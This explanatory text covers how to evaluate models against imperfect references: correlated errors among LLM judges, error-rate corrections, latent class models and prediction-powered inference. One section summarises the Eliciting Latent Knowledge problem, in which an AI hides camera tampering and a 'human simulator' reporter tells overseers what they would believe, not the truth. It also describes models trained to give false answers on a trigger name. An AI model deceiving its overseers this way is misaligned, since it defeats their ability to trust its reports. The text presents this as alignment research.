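*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that judges also compress the differences between models. The study used one model's answers as the answer key for dozens of others. Models less accurate than this judge scored too high because they got credit for repeating its mistakes, while more accurate models scored too low because they lost points wherever they were right and the judge was wrong. The inflation was greatest for models from the judge's own company or family.

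### How alike language models' errors are

Kim and colleagues also measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one set of four-option questions, pairs that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Similarity was higher for models from the same company, but it also rose with accuracy, even between models from different companies.

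Random choice is a low baseline for shared mistakes, because people and models both choose some wrong options more often than others. This tendency also makes a second model a poor check on the first. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

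Combining several language models into a panel therefore adds less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label sentence pairs from MNLI, the dataset described earlier. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. Kohli estimated how many independent judges would be equally informative:

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2.$$

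The same measure was 5.8 for human annotators. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and two-thirds of the items came from the groups with medium or high human disagreement. Some of the models' shared errors may therefore be defensible answers.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model in a group fails the same question. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition mathematics. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 questions, or 5.2%, whereas a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such questions, the true rate could be from 3.0% to 8.1%. When every model fails a question, the answer key may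 be wrong.

Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing a judge from a different model family did very little to reduce shared mistakes. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's internal activations whether it treats a claim as true. For 15 models, they measured how often two models' probes labeled the same false claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes labeled as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly. Two judges that are often wrong will often be wrong together even if their errors are independent, so a more accurate judge may help more than a less similar one.

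### Predicting the labeller instead of the truth

A model that learns from human labels gets its best score by predicting what the labeller will answer. In the 100-case example, a model that perfectly predicted the reference would score 100%, while one that always gave the true answer would score 80%, so training that rewards agreement will favour predicting the reference.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center report, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why this could be dangerous in an AI system that understands more than its overseers. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people approve the actions whose predicted video looks good. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the video still shows the diamond in place. To predict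 that video, the AI must represent the tampering internally, though the people watching see nothing wrong.

Developers could add a component, the "reporter", that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on simple situations in which people are confident of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A *direct translator* puts what the AI has worked out into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

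If every training label is correct, the two reporters give identical answers throughout training, so the score can't favour either. If people mislabel some training cases, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces the mistakes. The two differ when the camera fools people, which is when an honest answer matters most. In the tampering example, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

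Christiano and colleagues call this a counterexample to a training method and don't predict how often it would occur. They write that it isn't obvious which reporter the training would find. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, later proved that no training based only on feedback about a model's behaviour can guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. Such training could still produce an honest model in practice, and the proof doesn't cover methods that look inside the model.

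Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had already tried one in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They searched a model's activations for a pattern that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. Answers read from this pattern were 4% more accurate on average than the model's ordinary answers, and they stayed accurate when a prompt pushed the model towards wrong answers. The search uses no labels, so it can't learn labellers' mistakes from them. But Gorbett and colleagues note that other researchers have found such searches can pick up prominent features unrelated to truth.

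### Checks for shared errors

The most useful check is a second reference made by a different method. It doesn't have to be more accurate than the first, as long as it errs on different cases. Of the two models from the start of this section, the better one is right in 90 cases and scores 74% against the first reference, while the copying one is right in 78 and scores 94%. If both are scored against a second reference that is right only 70% of the time, but whose errors are independent of theirs, the better model scores 66% and the copying model 61%, so the ranking is correct.

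The second reference must not be influenced by the first or by the model. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI judge for teaching videos, a researcher settled the reference scores after reading the experts' ratings, their discussion and the AI's comments. Because the AI had influenced that reference, the study also compared the AI's scores with the average of the ratings 12 experts gave before seeing the AI's, leaving out the highest and lowest rating each time. Adding more language models as references also helps little if they all make the same mistakes, and it can distort the results of latent class models, which usually assume independent errors.

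A second check is to compare the model with raters who supplied none of its training labels. Testing on new cases isn't enough if the same raters score them. Hardy tested the models on new lessons, but the ratings came from the same pool of people. Suppose a model matches its training raters 90% of the time and new raters 75% of the time. If the training raters also match the new raters 75% of the time, the model may only be imitating the people who trained it. A model more accurate than the training raters should match the new raters more often than the training raters do, provided the two groups' errors are independent. Their errors may not be independent if both groups learned from the same manual.

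The third check is to corrupt some training labels on purpose and see whether the model reproduces the errors. An evaluator takes cases with known answers and changes their labels according to a rule, for example by labeling every scan that shows a pacemaker as healthy. The evaluator then tests the trained model on new scans of sick patients with pacemakers. If the model classifies them as healthy, it has learned the errors in the labels. Random changes would be a weaker test, because a model can average them out.

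*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) applies this idea to methods for recovering what a model has learned. It provides 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, each with true labels and false labels that imitate plausible mistakes. Researchers train a model to give the true answer when "Alice" appears in the prompt and the false one when "Bob" does. They can test whether a method recovers the true answer even when the prompt contains "Bob". The name explicitly signals which labels to follow, but ordinary training data seldom marks wrong labels.

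## Estimating accuracy when the truth is not observed

An evaluator who knows a reference's error rate can correct a model's score without knowing which cases the reference got wrong. If the error rate is unknown, an evaluator can sometimes estimate the error rates of several imperfect judges from how often they agree. These methods usually assume that the judges err independently, and the estimates can be badly wrong if they don't.

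### When the reference's error rates are known

Suppose people check a model's answers. They accept a right answer with probability $s$ and a wrong answer with probability $a$. If the model is right in a share $t$ of cases, the share of answers they accept is

$$r = st + a(1-t).$$

Solving for the model's true accuracy gives

$$t = \frac{r-a}{s-a}.$$

If $s$ is 0.9, $a$ is 0.2 and people accept 69% of the answers, the model's accuracy is 0.49/0.7, or 70%.

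The raw score is nearly right in this example because the errors almost cancel. Out of 1,000 answers, the checkers reject 70 of the 700 right ones and accept 60 of the 300 wrong ones. At the same error rates, a model that is right 90% of the time would score only 83%, because the checkers would reject 90 right answers and accept only 20 wrong ones.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it in a study of whether reviewers of scientific papers raise the same criticisms. The language model that compared the criticisms had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Before correction, it judged about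 5% to 8% of pairs involving a human reviewer similar, and about 20% of pairs of AI reviewers. At those error rates, the correction lowers 5% to about 2% but leaves 20% unchanged.

The correction divides by $s - a$, so it magnifies every error when the two rates are close. With rates of 0.9 and 0.2, a one-point error in $r$ becomes a 1.4-point error in $t$. With rates of 0.6 and 0.5, it becomes a ten-point error. If the rates are equal, the judge accepts the same share of answers however good the model is, and no correction is possible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore requires the judge to do better than random guessing.

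Evaluators also have to estimate $s$ and $a$, usually by running the judge on a *calibration set* of answers with trusted labels. If the judge marks $n$ new answers, and the calibration set has $n_1$ right answers and $n_0$ wrong ones, the standard error is approximately

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{s-a}\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + \frac{t^2 s(1-s)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-t)^2 a(1-a)}{n_0}}.$$

With 1,000 new answers and 100 calibration answers of each kind, the standard error in the example is 4 points. For a judge with rates of 0.6 and 0.5, it is 41 points, which makes the estimate useless. Marking more new answers shrinks only the first term under the square root.

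The formula can also give impossible results. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of work by AI transaction agents in which a language-model judge flagged no defects, though human reviewers confirmed 23. When the judge flags nothing, $r$ is zero, so the corrected defect rate is zero or negative.

Labeling a calibration set takes human time that could be spent marking the model's answers directly. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* compared the two options for 56 pairings of a judge with a model on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Using the judge would save human labels in only 6 of them. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it would take four times as many human labels as marking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 answers about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would be right almost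 as often as Claude Sonnet 5.

Evaluators need fewer labels if they measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model, but those rates may differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with $s - a$ at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Its raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

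### Correcting the sensitivity and specificity of a new test

Medical researchers usually want to know a new test's sensitivity and specificity as well as how common a disease is. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a new test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The reference has a sensitivity of only 80% and a specificity of 70%. If their errors are independent, the expected results are:

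| | Reference positive | Reference negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test positive | 237 | 103 | 340 |
| New test negative | 213 | 447 | 660 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

Scored against this reference, the new test has a sensitivity of 237/450, or 53%, and a specificity of 447/550, or 81%. An evaluator who knows the reference's error rates can recover the true values by using the formula for $t$ twice, with $s = 0.8$ and $a = 0.3$.

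1. The reference calls 45% of all patients positive, so (0.45 − 0.3)/0.5, or 30%, are ill. That is 300 patients.
2. Among the 340 patients the new test calls positive, the reference calls 69.7% positive, so (0.697 − 0.3)/0.5, or 79.4%, are ill. That is 270 patients.
3. The new test therefore found 270 of the 300 ill patients, a sensitivity of 90%. Its other 70 positives are among the 700 healthy patients, so its specificity is also 90%.

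Staquet and colleagues published this correction in 1981. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (2021) shows that it is equivalent to one Gart and Buck published in 1966. In the same paper, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues compared it with Brenner's 1996 correction, using simulated patients whose true condition they knew. When errors were independent, Staquet's method was accurate whether the new test was better or worse than the reference, though they recommend using more than 200 patients when the new test is better. Brenner's method did worse than no correction.

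The table shows why. Brenner's formula gives a sensitivity of 42% and a specificity of 75%, both further from the truth than the uncorrected values. The formula in effect treats the reference's sensitivity as the chance that a patient with a positive reference result is ill. Here that sensitivity is 80%, but only 240 of the 450 such patients, or 53%, are ill.

Staquet's method has problems too. It can produce impossible values when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients have the condition. On data from tooth decay studies, it gave two devices sensitivities of 104% and 109%, and in another analysis it estimated that 120% of the teeth were decayed. Both methods failed in the simulations when the new test and the reference tended to make the same errors. Step 2 above would then be wrong, because the reference would be more likely to give a false positive when the new test had also given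 one.

The result also depends on where the "known" error rates come from. One study of anal cytology in people with HIV took the error rates for its reference, a biopsy, from a gynaecological study. With a biopsy specificity of 91%, Staquet's method raises the sensitivity of cytology from 65% to 89%. If the specificity were 95%, the corrected sensitivity would be 75%.

### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

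Often nobody has measured the raters' error rates. Dawid and Skene proposed an algorithm in 1979 that estimates each rater's error rates from the labels alone. It fits a *latent class model*, which treats the true category as unobserved and relies on patterns of agreement among the raters.

Suppose three raters each label 200 cases "yes" or "no":

| Who disagrees | Labels from A, B and C | Cases |
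|---|---|---|
| Nobody | yes, yes, yes / no, no, no | 45 / 45 |
| C alone | yes, yes, no / no, no, yes | 21 / 21 |
| B alone | yes, no, yes / no, yes, no | 21 / 21 |
| A alone | yes, no, no / no, yes, yes | 13 / 13 |

1. Take the majority vote as a provisional answer to every case. Half the answers are "yes".
2. Score each rater against these answers. A matches 174 of 200, or 87%, and B and C each match 158, or 79%. The algorithm normally estimates a separate sensitivity and specificity for each rater, but the two are equal here because the table is symmetrical.
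3. Use these scores to work out how likely each case is to be a "yes". Take a case where A says yes and the others say no. If the truth is "yes", the chance of these labels is 0.87 × 0.21 × 0.21, or 0.038. If it is "no", the chance is 0.13 × 0.79 × 0.79, or 0.081. "Yes" and "no" are equally common, so the probability of "yes" is 0.038/(0.038 + 0.081), or 32%.
4. Score the raters again, counting that case as 0.32 of a "yes" and 0.68 of a "no".
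5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

| Round | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B and C | Chance of "yes" when only A says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 79% | 32% |
| 2 | 85% | 74% | 41% |
| 7 | 87% | 71% | 51% |
| Final | 90% | 70% | 62% |

In the end, A's vote outweighs the other two combined. If the raters' errors are independent, the final labels are right 90% of the time, compared with 87% for the majority vote.

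The algorithm can find the best rater without an answer key because accurate raters agree with everyone more often. A agrees with B on 66% of cases and with C on 66%, but B and C agree on only 58%. For symmetrical raters like these, let $x$ be twice a rater's accuracy minus 1. If errors are independent, multiplying two raters' values of $x$ gives twice their rate of agreement minus 1. So $x_Ax_B$ and $x_Ax_C$ are 0.32, $x_Bx_C$ is 0.16, and

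$$x_A = \sqrt{\frac{x_Ax_B \times x_Ax_C}{x_Bx_C}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.32 \times 0.32}{0.16}} = 0.8,$$

which is an accuracy of 90%.

The square root could also be −0.8. That would make A right 10% of the time and B and C 30%, with every true answer reversed. The labels fit both solutions equally well, so evaluators have to assume that the raters are mostly right. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the algorithm to language-model judges, chooses the solution that agrees more closely with the majority votes.

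A few trusted labels can also determine the direction. *HERO* (Ruan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses expert labels from earlier evaluations to estimate each annotator's sensitivity and specificity, then applies those estimates to a new evaluation that has no expert labels. In its data, the seven annotators' agreement with the experts ranged from below 40% to above 80%, so weighting their votes equally would have been a poor choice. The method assumes that each annotator's error rates are the same in the new task as in the old ones.

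### Two tests in two populations

Two raters labeling one group of cases don't provide enough information to estimate both raters' error rates. Their yes-or-no labels can combine in four ways, but the shares of cases with each combination add up to 1, so the data provide only three independent values. There are five unknowns: each rater's sensitivity and specificity, and the prevalence, which is the share of cases that are truly positive.

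Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two tests can be enough to estimate accuracy without knowing the truth if researchers give both tests to two populations with different prevalences. The second population adds three independent frequencies but only one unknown, its own prevalence.

| Design | Unknowns | Independent observations |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one population | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 | 3 |
| Two tests, two populations | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
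| Three tests, one population | 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 | 7 |

If the prevalence is the same in both populations, the second adds no new information, and the method can't estimate the unknowns separately. The method also assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations and that the two tests' errors are independent.

Hui and Walter used results from two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, in 555 people in a school district in the southern US and 1,322 people at a sanatorium in Missouri. Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the data in *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* and estimated prevalences of 2.8% in the school district and 71.6% at the sanatorium. Scored against the Mantoux test, the Tine test had a specificity of 95.1%. The model's estimate was 98.3%, because the Mantoux test had missed some infections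 that the Tine test found.

*Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (2022) and *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) apply the method to machine-learning classifiers. An evaluator could use it by having two judges mark the answers of a weak model and a strong one. But Fiedler's biology results show that a judge can be far better at marking one model's answers than another's, which would break the assumption that each judge's error rates are the same for both models.

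When there are as many unknowns as observations, the estimates usually reproduce the data exactly, so a good fit is no evidence that the assumptions are true.

### When the fit is good and the estimates are wrong

Suppose that A is still right 90% of the time and B and C 70%, but B and C make many of the same mistakes and agree with each other on 90% of cases. Out of 200 cases, all three raters would agree on 122, B and C would each be the odd one out on 10, and A would be the odd one out on 58. A latent class model that assumes the raters make errors independently estimates that A is right 68% of the time and B and C 95%. These estimates match every count in the table, so no test of fit could detect the error. The model wrongly ranks A below B and C because, if errors were independent, two raters could agree that often only if both were very accurate.

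With more tests than the minimum, researchers can check the assumption, though not easily. Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018), in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, studied five tests for campylobacter, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea, in 623 French patients. Laboratories usually grow the bacterium in a culture, but it is fragile and the culture misses some infections. Three of the newer tests detect the bacterium's antigens, so they might make the same errors. Asselineau and colleagues fitted three models:

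| | All five tests negative | All five tests positive | Overall fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed patients | 522 | 41 | |
| Independent errors | 519.6 | 34.2 | Rejected |
| Errors related across all five tests | 521.2 | 42.4 | Rejected |
| Errors related among the three antigen tests | 522.1 | 40.2 | Not rejected |

Formal tests strongly rejected the independence model, although its predictions look close to the data. Standard tests of fit were unreliable because most combinations of results occurred in few patients or none, so Asselineau and colleagues simulated 500 datasets from each model to see how large a mismatch chance would produce. Even the best model passed only narrowly, and two pairs of diagnostic tests failed a separate check for remaining dependence. Under that model, culture detects an estimated 82% of infections, and an estimated 10.5% of the patients were infected, compared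 with 9.0% by culture alone.

Statistical models with different assumptions about dependence can also fit the data equally well but give different sensitivities and specificities. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) cites studies in which this happened. Asselineau and colleagues used their knowledge of how the tests work to decide which dependence to include. Evaluators know much less about why two language models make the same mistake.

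Asking one model repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge 250 answers ten times each under three prompts. On the 150 answers that were evenly split between right and wrong, ten judgments from one model provided only as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent judgments. A model that misjudged an answer once tended to misjudge it every time.

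Zhang and Martinez then fitted a latent class model that treated the ten judgments as independent. They did this for 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set, and compared the estimates with human labels. None of the 42 combinations had a 95% interval for how often the model accepts wrong answers that contained the value from the human labels. A second latent class model, which allowed for correlated judgments, did much better. On the evenly split set, 90% of its intervals contained that value, but they were about twelve times as wide as the first model's.

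Panels of different models also make correlated errors. The majority vote of the nine judges Kohli tested was right on 72% of the MNLI items, although independent judges with the same error rates should have reached about 94%. Across four datasets, Dawid and Skene's algorithm and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of such gaps, even with access to the correct answers.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, consider a panel of judges whose errors may be related in any way. Without outside information, every value of $t$ from 0% to 100% fits the data, because the judges might have given the same labels whatever the truth was.

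Outside checks on a judge's error rates narrow the range. If the judge accepts at least a share $s$ of right answers and at most a share $a$ of wrong ones, then

$$\frac{r-a}{1-a} \leq t \leq \frac{r}{s}.$$

In the first example in this section, with limits of 0.9 and 0.2 and an acceptance rate of 69%, the model's accuracy is between 61% and 77%. Calculating the exact answer of 70% required knowing both rates exactly.

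### Combining many cheap labels with a few trusted ones

*Prediction-powered inference* uses trusted labels to correct the average of a judge's labels, without modeling how the judge makes errors. Suppose a language-model judge accepts 69% of 10,000 answers. Experts mark another 200 answers, chosen at random from the same source, and accept 71%. The judge accepts 70% of those 200, one percentage point less than the experts. Adding that point to 69% gives an estimate of 70%.

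In general,

$$\text{estimate} = E + \lambda\,(J_{\text{all}} - J_{\text{sample}}),$$

where $E$ is the share of the sample that the experts accept, and $J_{\text{all}}$ and $J_{\text{sample}}$ are the shares that the judge accepts in the large set and in the sample. The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the judge gets. The example uses 1, and a value of 0 would ignore the judge. A later version, PPI++, chooses $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

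*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that for any fixed $\lambda$, the estimate is right on average even if the judge is biased, because the same bias appears in both of the judge's shares and cancels. Trusting the judge's labels without correction is much riskier. In every application that *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) reports, treating a machine's predictions as correct produced an interval that missed the true value.

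The method can also be more precise than correcting for the judge's error rates. These are the standard errors for the judge from the first example, which accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, when the model is right 70% of the time:

| Method, with 200 expert labels and 10,000 judged answers | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 3.2 points |
| Correction using estimated error rates | 3.4 points |
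| Prediction-powered, $\lambda = 1$ | 2.6 points |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda = 0.69$ | 2.4 points |

The correction does slightly worse than the expert labels alone because it uses them only to estimate the judge's error rates, not to measure the model's accuracy directly. The last method is as precise as about 380 expert labels would be without a judge.

A weak judge can make the estimate worse than one from the trusted labels alone, because PPI++ has to estimate $\lambda$ from those labels, which adds noise. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, prove that when the labels follow a bell curve, PPI++ beats $n$ trusted labels alone only if the judge's labels and the trusted labels correlate at $1/\sqrt{n-2}$ or more. With 18 trusted labels, the correlation has to be at least 0.25. In Fiedler's biology comparison, where the judge was poor, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead,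 but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8.

The trusted labels must also come from a random sample of the answers under evaluation, so labels from experts who rechecked only disputed cases would not qualify. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered estimates can be biased when the calibration answers differ from the test answers, for example because they contain a larger share of correct answers. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works then, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

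Prediction-powered inference estimates how the experts would judge all the answers, so it inherits their errors. Suppose the experts accept 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and a model is right 98% of the time. The experts would accept 93.3% of its answers, and the estimate would center on 93.3% however many labels from the AI judge the evaluator added. If the judge had learned from the same experts and shared their mistakes, the two would disagree less often, and the narrower interval around 93.3% would make the wrong estimate look more certain.

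An evaluator who knows the experts' error rates can correct for them with the first formula in this section, which gives (0.933 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10) = 0.98. Measuring those rates requires labels more reliable than the experts' own.

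## Testing whether a model is better than its human judges

Suppose a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats their average of 60 but outscores only one of them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) uses this example to show how misleading an average can be.

Evaluators who compare models with people often confuse four claims. A model can *replace* a human rater if the labels do not become unacceptably worse. An evaluator may accept a model that is slightly worse than a person because it is cheaper. A model is *better than the average rater* if its accuracy exceeds the raters' average accuracy. Being *better than the best rater* is harder, and being *better than the panel* is usually harder still, because combining labels cancels individual mistakes. If five raters are each right 80% of the time on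 yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. A model that is right 90% of the time is then better than every rater but worse than the panel.

On an exam, the answer key settles all three claims. Several procedures are meant to test them without an answer key, using only the human and model labels.

### Bounds on accuracy

Xu, Walder and Xu (2023), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, calculate the highest accuracy that the average rater could have and the lowest accuracy that the model could have. If the model's minimum is above the raters' maximum, the model is better than the average rater. For the five raters and the model just described, the procedure works like this:

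1. Calculate how often each pair of raters agrees, and average over the pairs. Here the average is 68%.
2. Take the square root, which is 82.5%. This is the raters' maximum.
3. Combine the raters' labels into a panel label and calculate how often the model matches it. Here the model matches it 85.4% of the time. This is the model's minimum.
4. Compare the two. Since 85.4% is more than 82.5%, the model passes.

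The raters' maximum accuracy can be calculated from how often they agree, because two raters always agree when both are right. Xu and colleagues assume that one rater being right does not make another less likely to be right, which is plausible because some questions are easy for everyone. Two raters with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ are then both right at least $p_1p_2$ of the time, so they agree at least that often. If both have accuracy $p$, their agreement rate is at least $p^2$, so $p$ is at most the square root of that rate. The bound still holds when raters share mistakes, but it is higher because shared mistakes raise agreement.

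The square root can be too low when raters differ in accuracy. A rater who is always right and one who is right 60% of the time agree on 60% of cases. The square root of 0.6 is 77%, but their average accuracy is 80%. A stricter version avoids this by also counting each rater's perfect agreement with themselves. For $K$ raters with an average agreement of $a$,

$$\text{average accuracy} \leq \sqrt{\frac{1+(K-1)a}{K}}.$$

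This gives 89% for the two raters. For the five raters it gives 86.3%, which the model's 85.4% does not beat.

For the minimum on the model's accuracy, Xu and colleagues make a different assumption: where the panel is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one. The model agrees with the panel when both are right and when it repeats one of the panel's mistakes. Under the assumption, where the panel is wrong, the model gives the right answer at least as often as it repeats the mistake, so its accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the panel.

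A model can fail this test and still be much better than the raters. When only three of the five raters vote, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, and the model matches the majority 81.7% of the time. The model fails because 81.7% is below the raters' maximum of 82.5%, even though it is ten percentage points more accurate than they are.

### Shapes, sentences and film reviews

To check the method against known answers, Xu and colleagues generated images of 20 to 40 coloured shapes. Ten online workers named the most common colour in 100 images and the most common shape in another 100. The workers were right 84% of the time on colours and 54% on shapes. For each task, the researchers trained a stronger and a weaker image model.

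Both assumptions held. On shapes, for instance, a worker's accuracy rose from 54% to 59% when another worker was right. When the workers' majority vote was wrong about the shape, the stronger model was right 89% of the time and the weaker one 58%. The stronger model also passed the stricter version of the test once the panel had more than four workers for colours and more than six for shapes. The weaker colour model was very close to the workers' maximum, so the test could not clearly distinguish the two.

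Xu and colleagues then applied the method to published results on two language datasets, SNLI and SST. SNLI uses the same question about pairs of sentences as MNLI, described earlier. The task in SST is to judge how positive a sentence from a film review is, with either two or five possible answers.

| Task | Raters per item | Raters' maximum | Stricter version | Best model's agreement with the panel |
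|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 5 | 0.879 | 0.904 | 0.919 |
| Film reviews, two answers | 3 | 0.939 | 0.960 | 0.971 |
| Film reviews, five answers | 3 | 0.660 | 0.790 | 0.591 |

The best models, which date from 2020 and are now long outdated, passed both versions on the first two tasks. No model passed on the task with five answers, but this does not show that people were better at it. A maximum of 0.660 means that two raters agreed only 44% of the time, and a panel of three such raters is so noisy that even an excellent model might not match it often enough to pass.

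Because each test set is only a sample, Xu and colleagues also calculate a minimum confidence that the model is better:

$$S = 1 - e^{-2Nt_h^2} - e^{-2Nt_m^2}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of items, and $t_h$ and $t_m$ are allowances for sampling error in the human and model figures, chosen so that they add up to the gap between the two bounds. For the best SNLI model, tested on 10,000 sentence pairs, $S$ was 0.9999. For the best film-review model, tested on 1,821 sentences, it was 0.62.

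Those values use the looser bound. With the stricter bound, the same formula gives about 0.7 for SNLI and less than zero for film reviews, so it provides no assurance for the film reviews. The looser bound is defensible for these datasets because the labels came from a large pool of workers rather than a few fixed people whose accuracies might differ. The stricter bound is safer for a small fixed panel.

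### A model that learned from the same raters

The colour and shape models learned from generated images with correct labels, so they could not have picked up the workers' mistakes. The language models learned from human labels in the same datasets, so the assumption about the panel's mistakes is much less safe for them.

Suppose five people label 100 comments as hateful or harmless. All five are right about 80 of them. The other 20 are hateful and sarcastic. Two raters recognise them as hateful, but the other three think sarcasm is always harmless. The average rater is right 88% of the time. Pairs of raters also agree on 88% of comments on average, so the raters' maximum is 94%, or 95% in the stricter version, and both are valid bounds.

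A model that learns from the majority labels will classify the sarcastic comments as harmless. It is right on 80% of the comments, but it matches the panel label on all 100. By this procedure, the model would therefore be at least 100% accurate and better than the average rater, when it is actually eight percentage points less accurate.

A model's agreement with the panel can exceed its accuracy by no more than the share of cases where the panel is wrong. On SNLI, the best model was four points above the raters' maximum, so, sampling error aside, it deserved to pass if the panel label was wrong on no more than 4% of sentence pairs. If the panel was wrong more often, whether the model deserved to pass depends on how many of the panel's mistakes it repeated, and SNLI has no independent answer key for counting them. Xu and colleagues advise collecting a small number of known answers to check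 both assumptions.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues ask whether a model can replace a human rater. Their test needs at least three raters, and they suggest 50 to 100 items. It works as follows for labels:

1. Set one rater aside. For each item, count how many of the remaining raters chose the same label as the model, and how many chose the same label as the rater who was set aside.
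2. Calculate $\rho_{\text{model}}$, the share of items on which the model's count is at least as high as the rater's, and $\rho_{\text{human}}$, the share on which the rater's count is at least as high as the model's. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether $\rho_{\text{model}}$ is significantly greater than $\rho_{\text{human}} - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the money and effort that the model saves. If it is, the model "wins" against that rater.
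4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

For numerical ratings, the test compares distances from the other raters' scores instead of counting matches. The statistic in step 3 is

$$t = \frac{(\rho_{\text{human}} - \rho_{\text{model}}) - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $s$ is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. A sufficiently negative $t$ counts as a win for the model.

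Suppose an expert is closer to the other raters on 20 of 100 items, the model is closer on 15, and they tie on 65. Then $\rho_{\text{human}}$ is 0.85, $\rho_{\text{model}}$ is 0.80 and $s$ is about 0.59. Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance of 0.2 for experts, so $t$ is −2.5 and the model wins even though the expert was closer more often. With their recommended allowance of 0.1 for crowd workers, $t$ is −0.8 and the model does not win.

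They tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which newer models have since replaced. These are the results when the prompt contained no examples:

| Task | Raters | Allowance | Raters beaten by the most successful model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between words | 8 crowd workers | 0.10 | 50% |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | 4 experts | 0.20 | 75% |
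| Comparing chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0% |
| Framing of climate news | 4 skilled raters | 0.15 | 100% |
| Sentiment about aspects of restaurants | 10 crowd workers | 0.10 | 90% |
| Restaurant star ratings | 10 crowd workers | 0.10 | 90% |
| Quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0% |
| Quality of prompts | 13 skilled raters | 0.15 | 92% |
| Features of skin lesions | 6 skilled raters | 0.15 | 100% |
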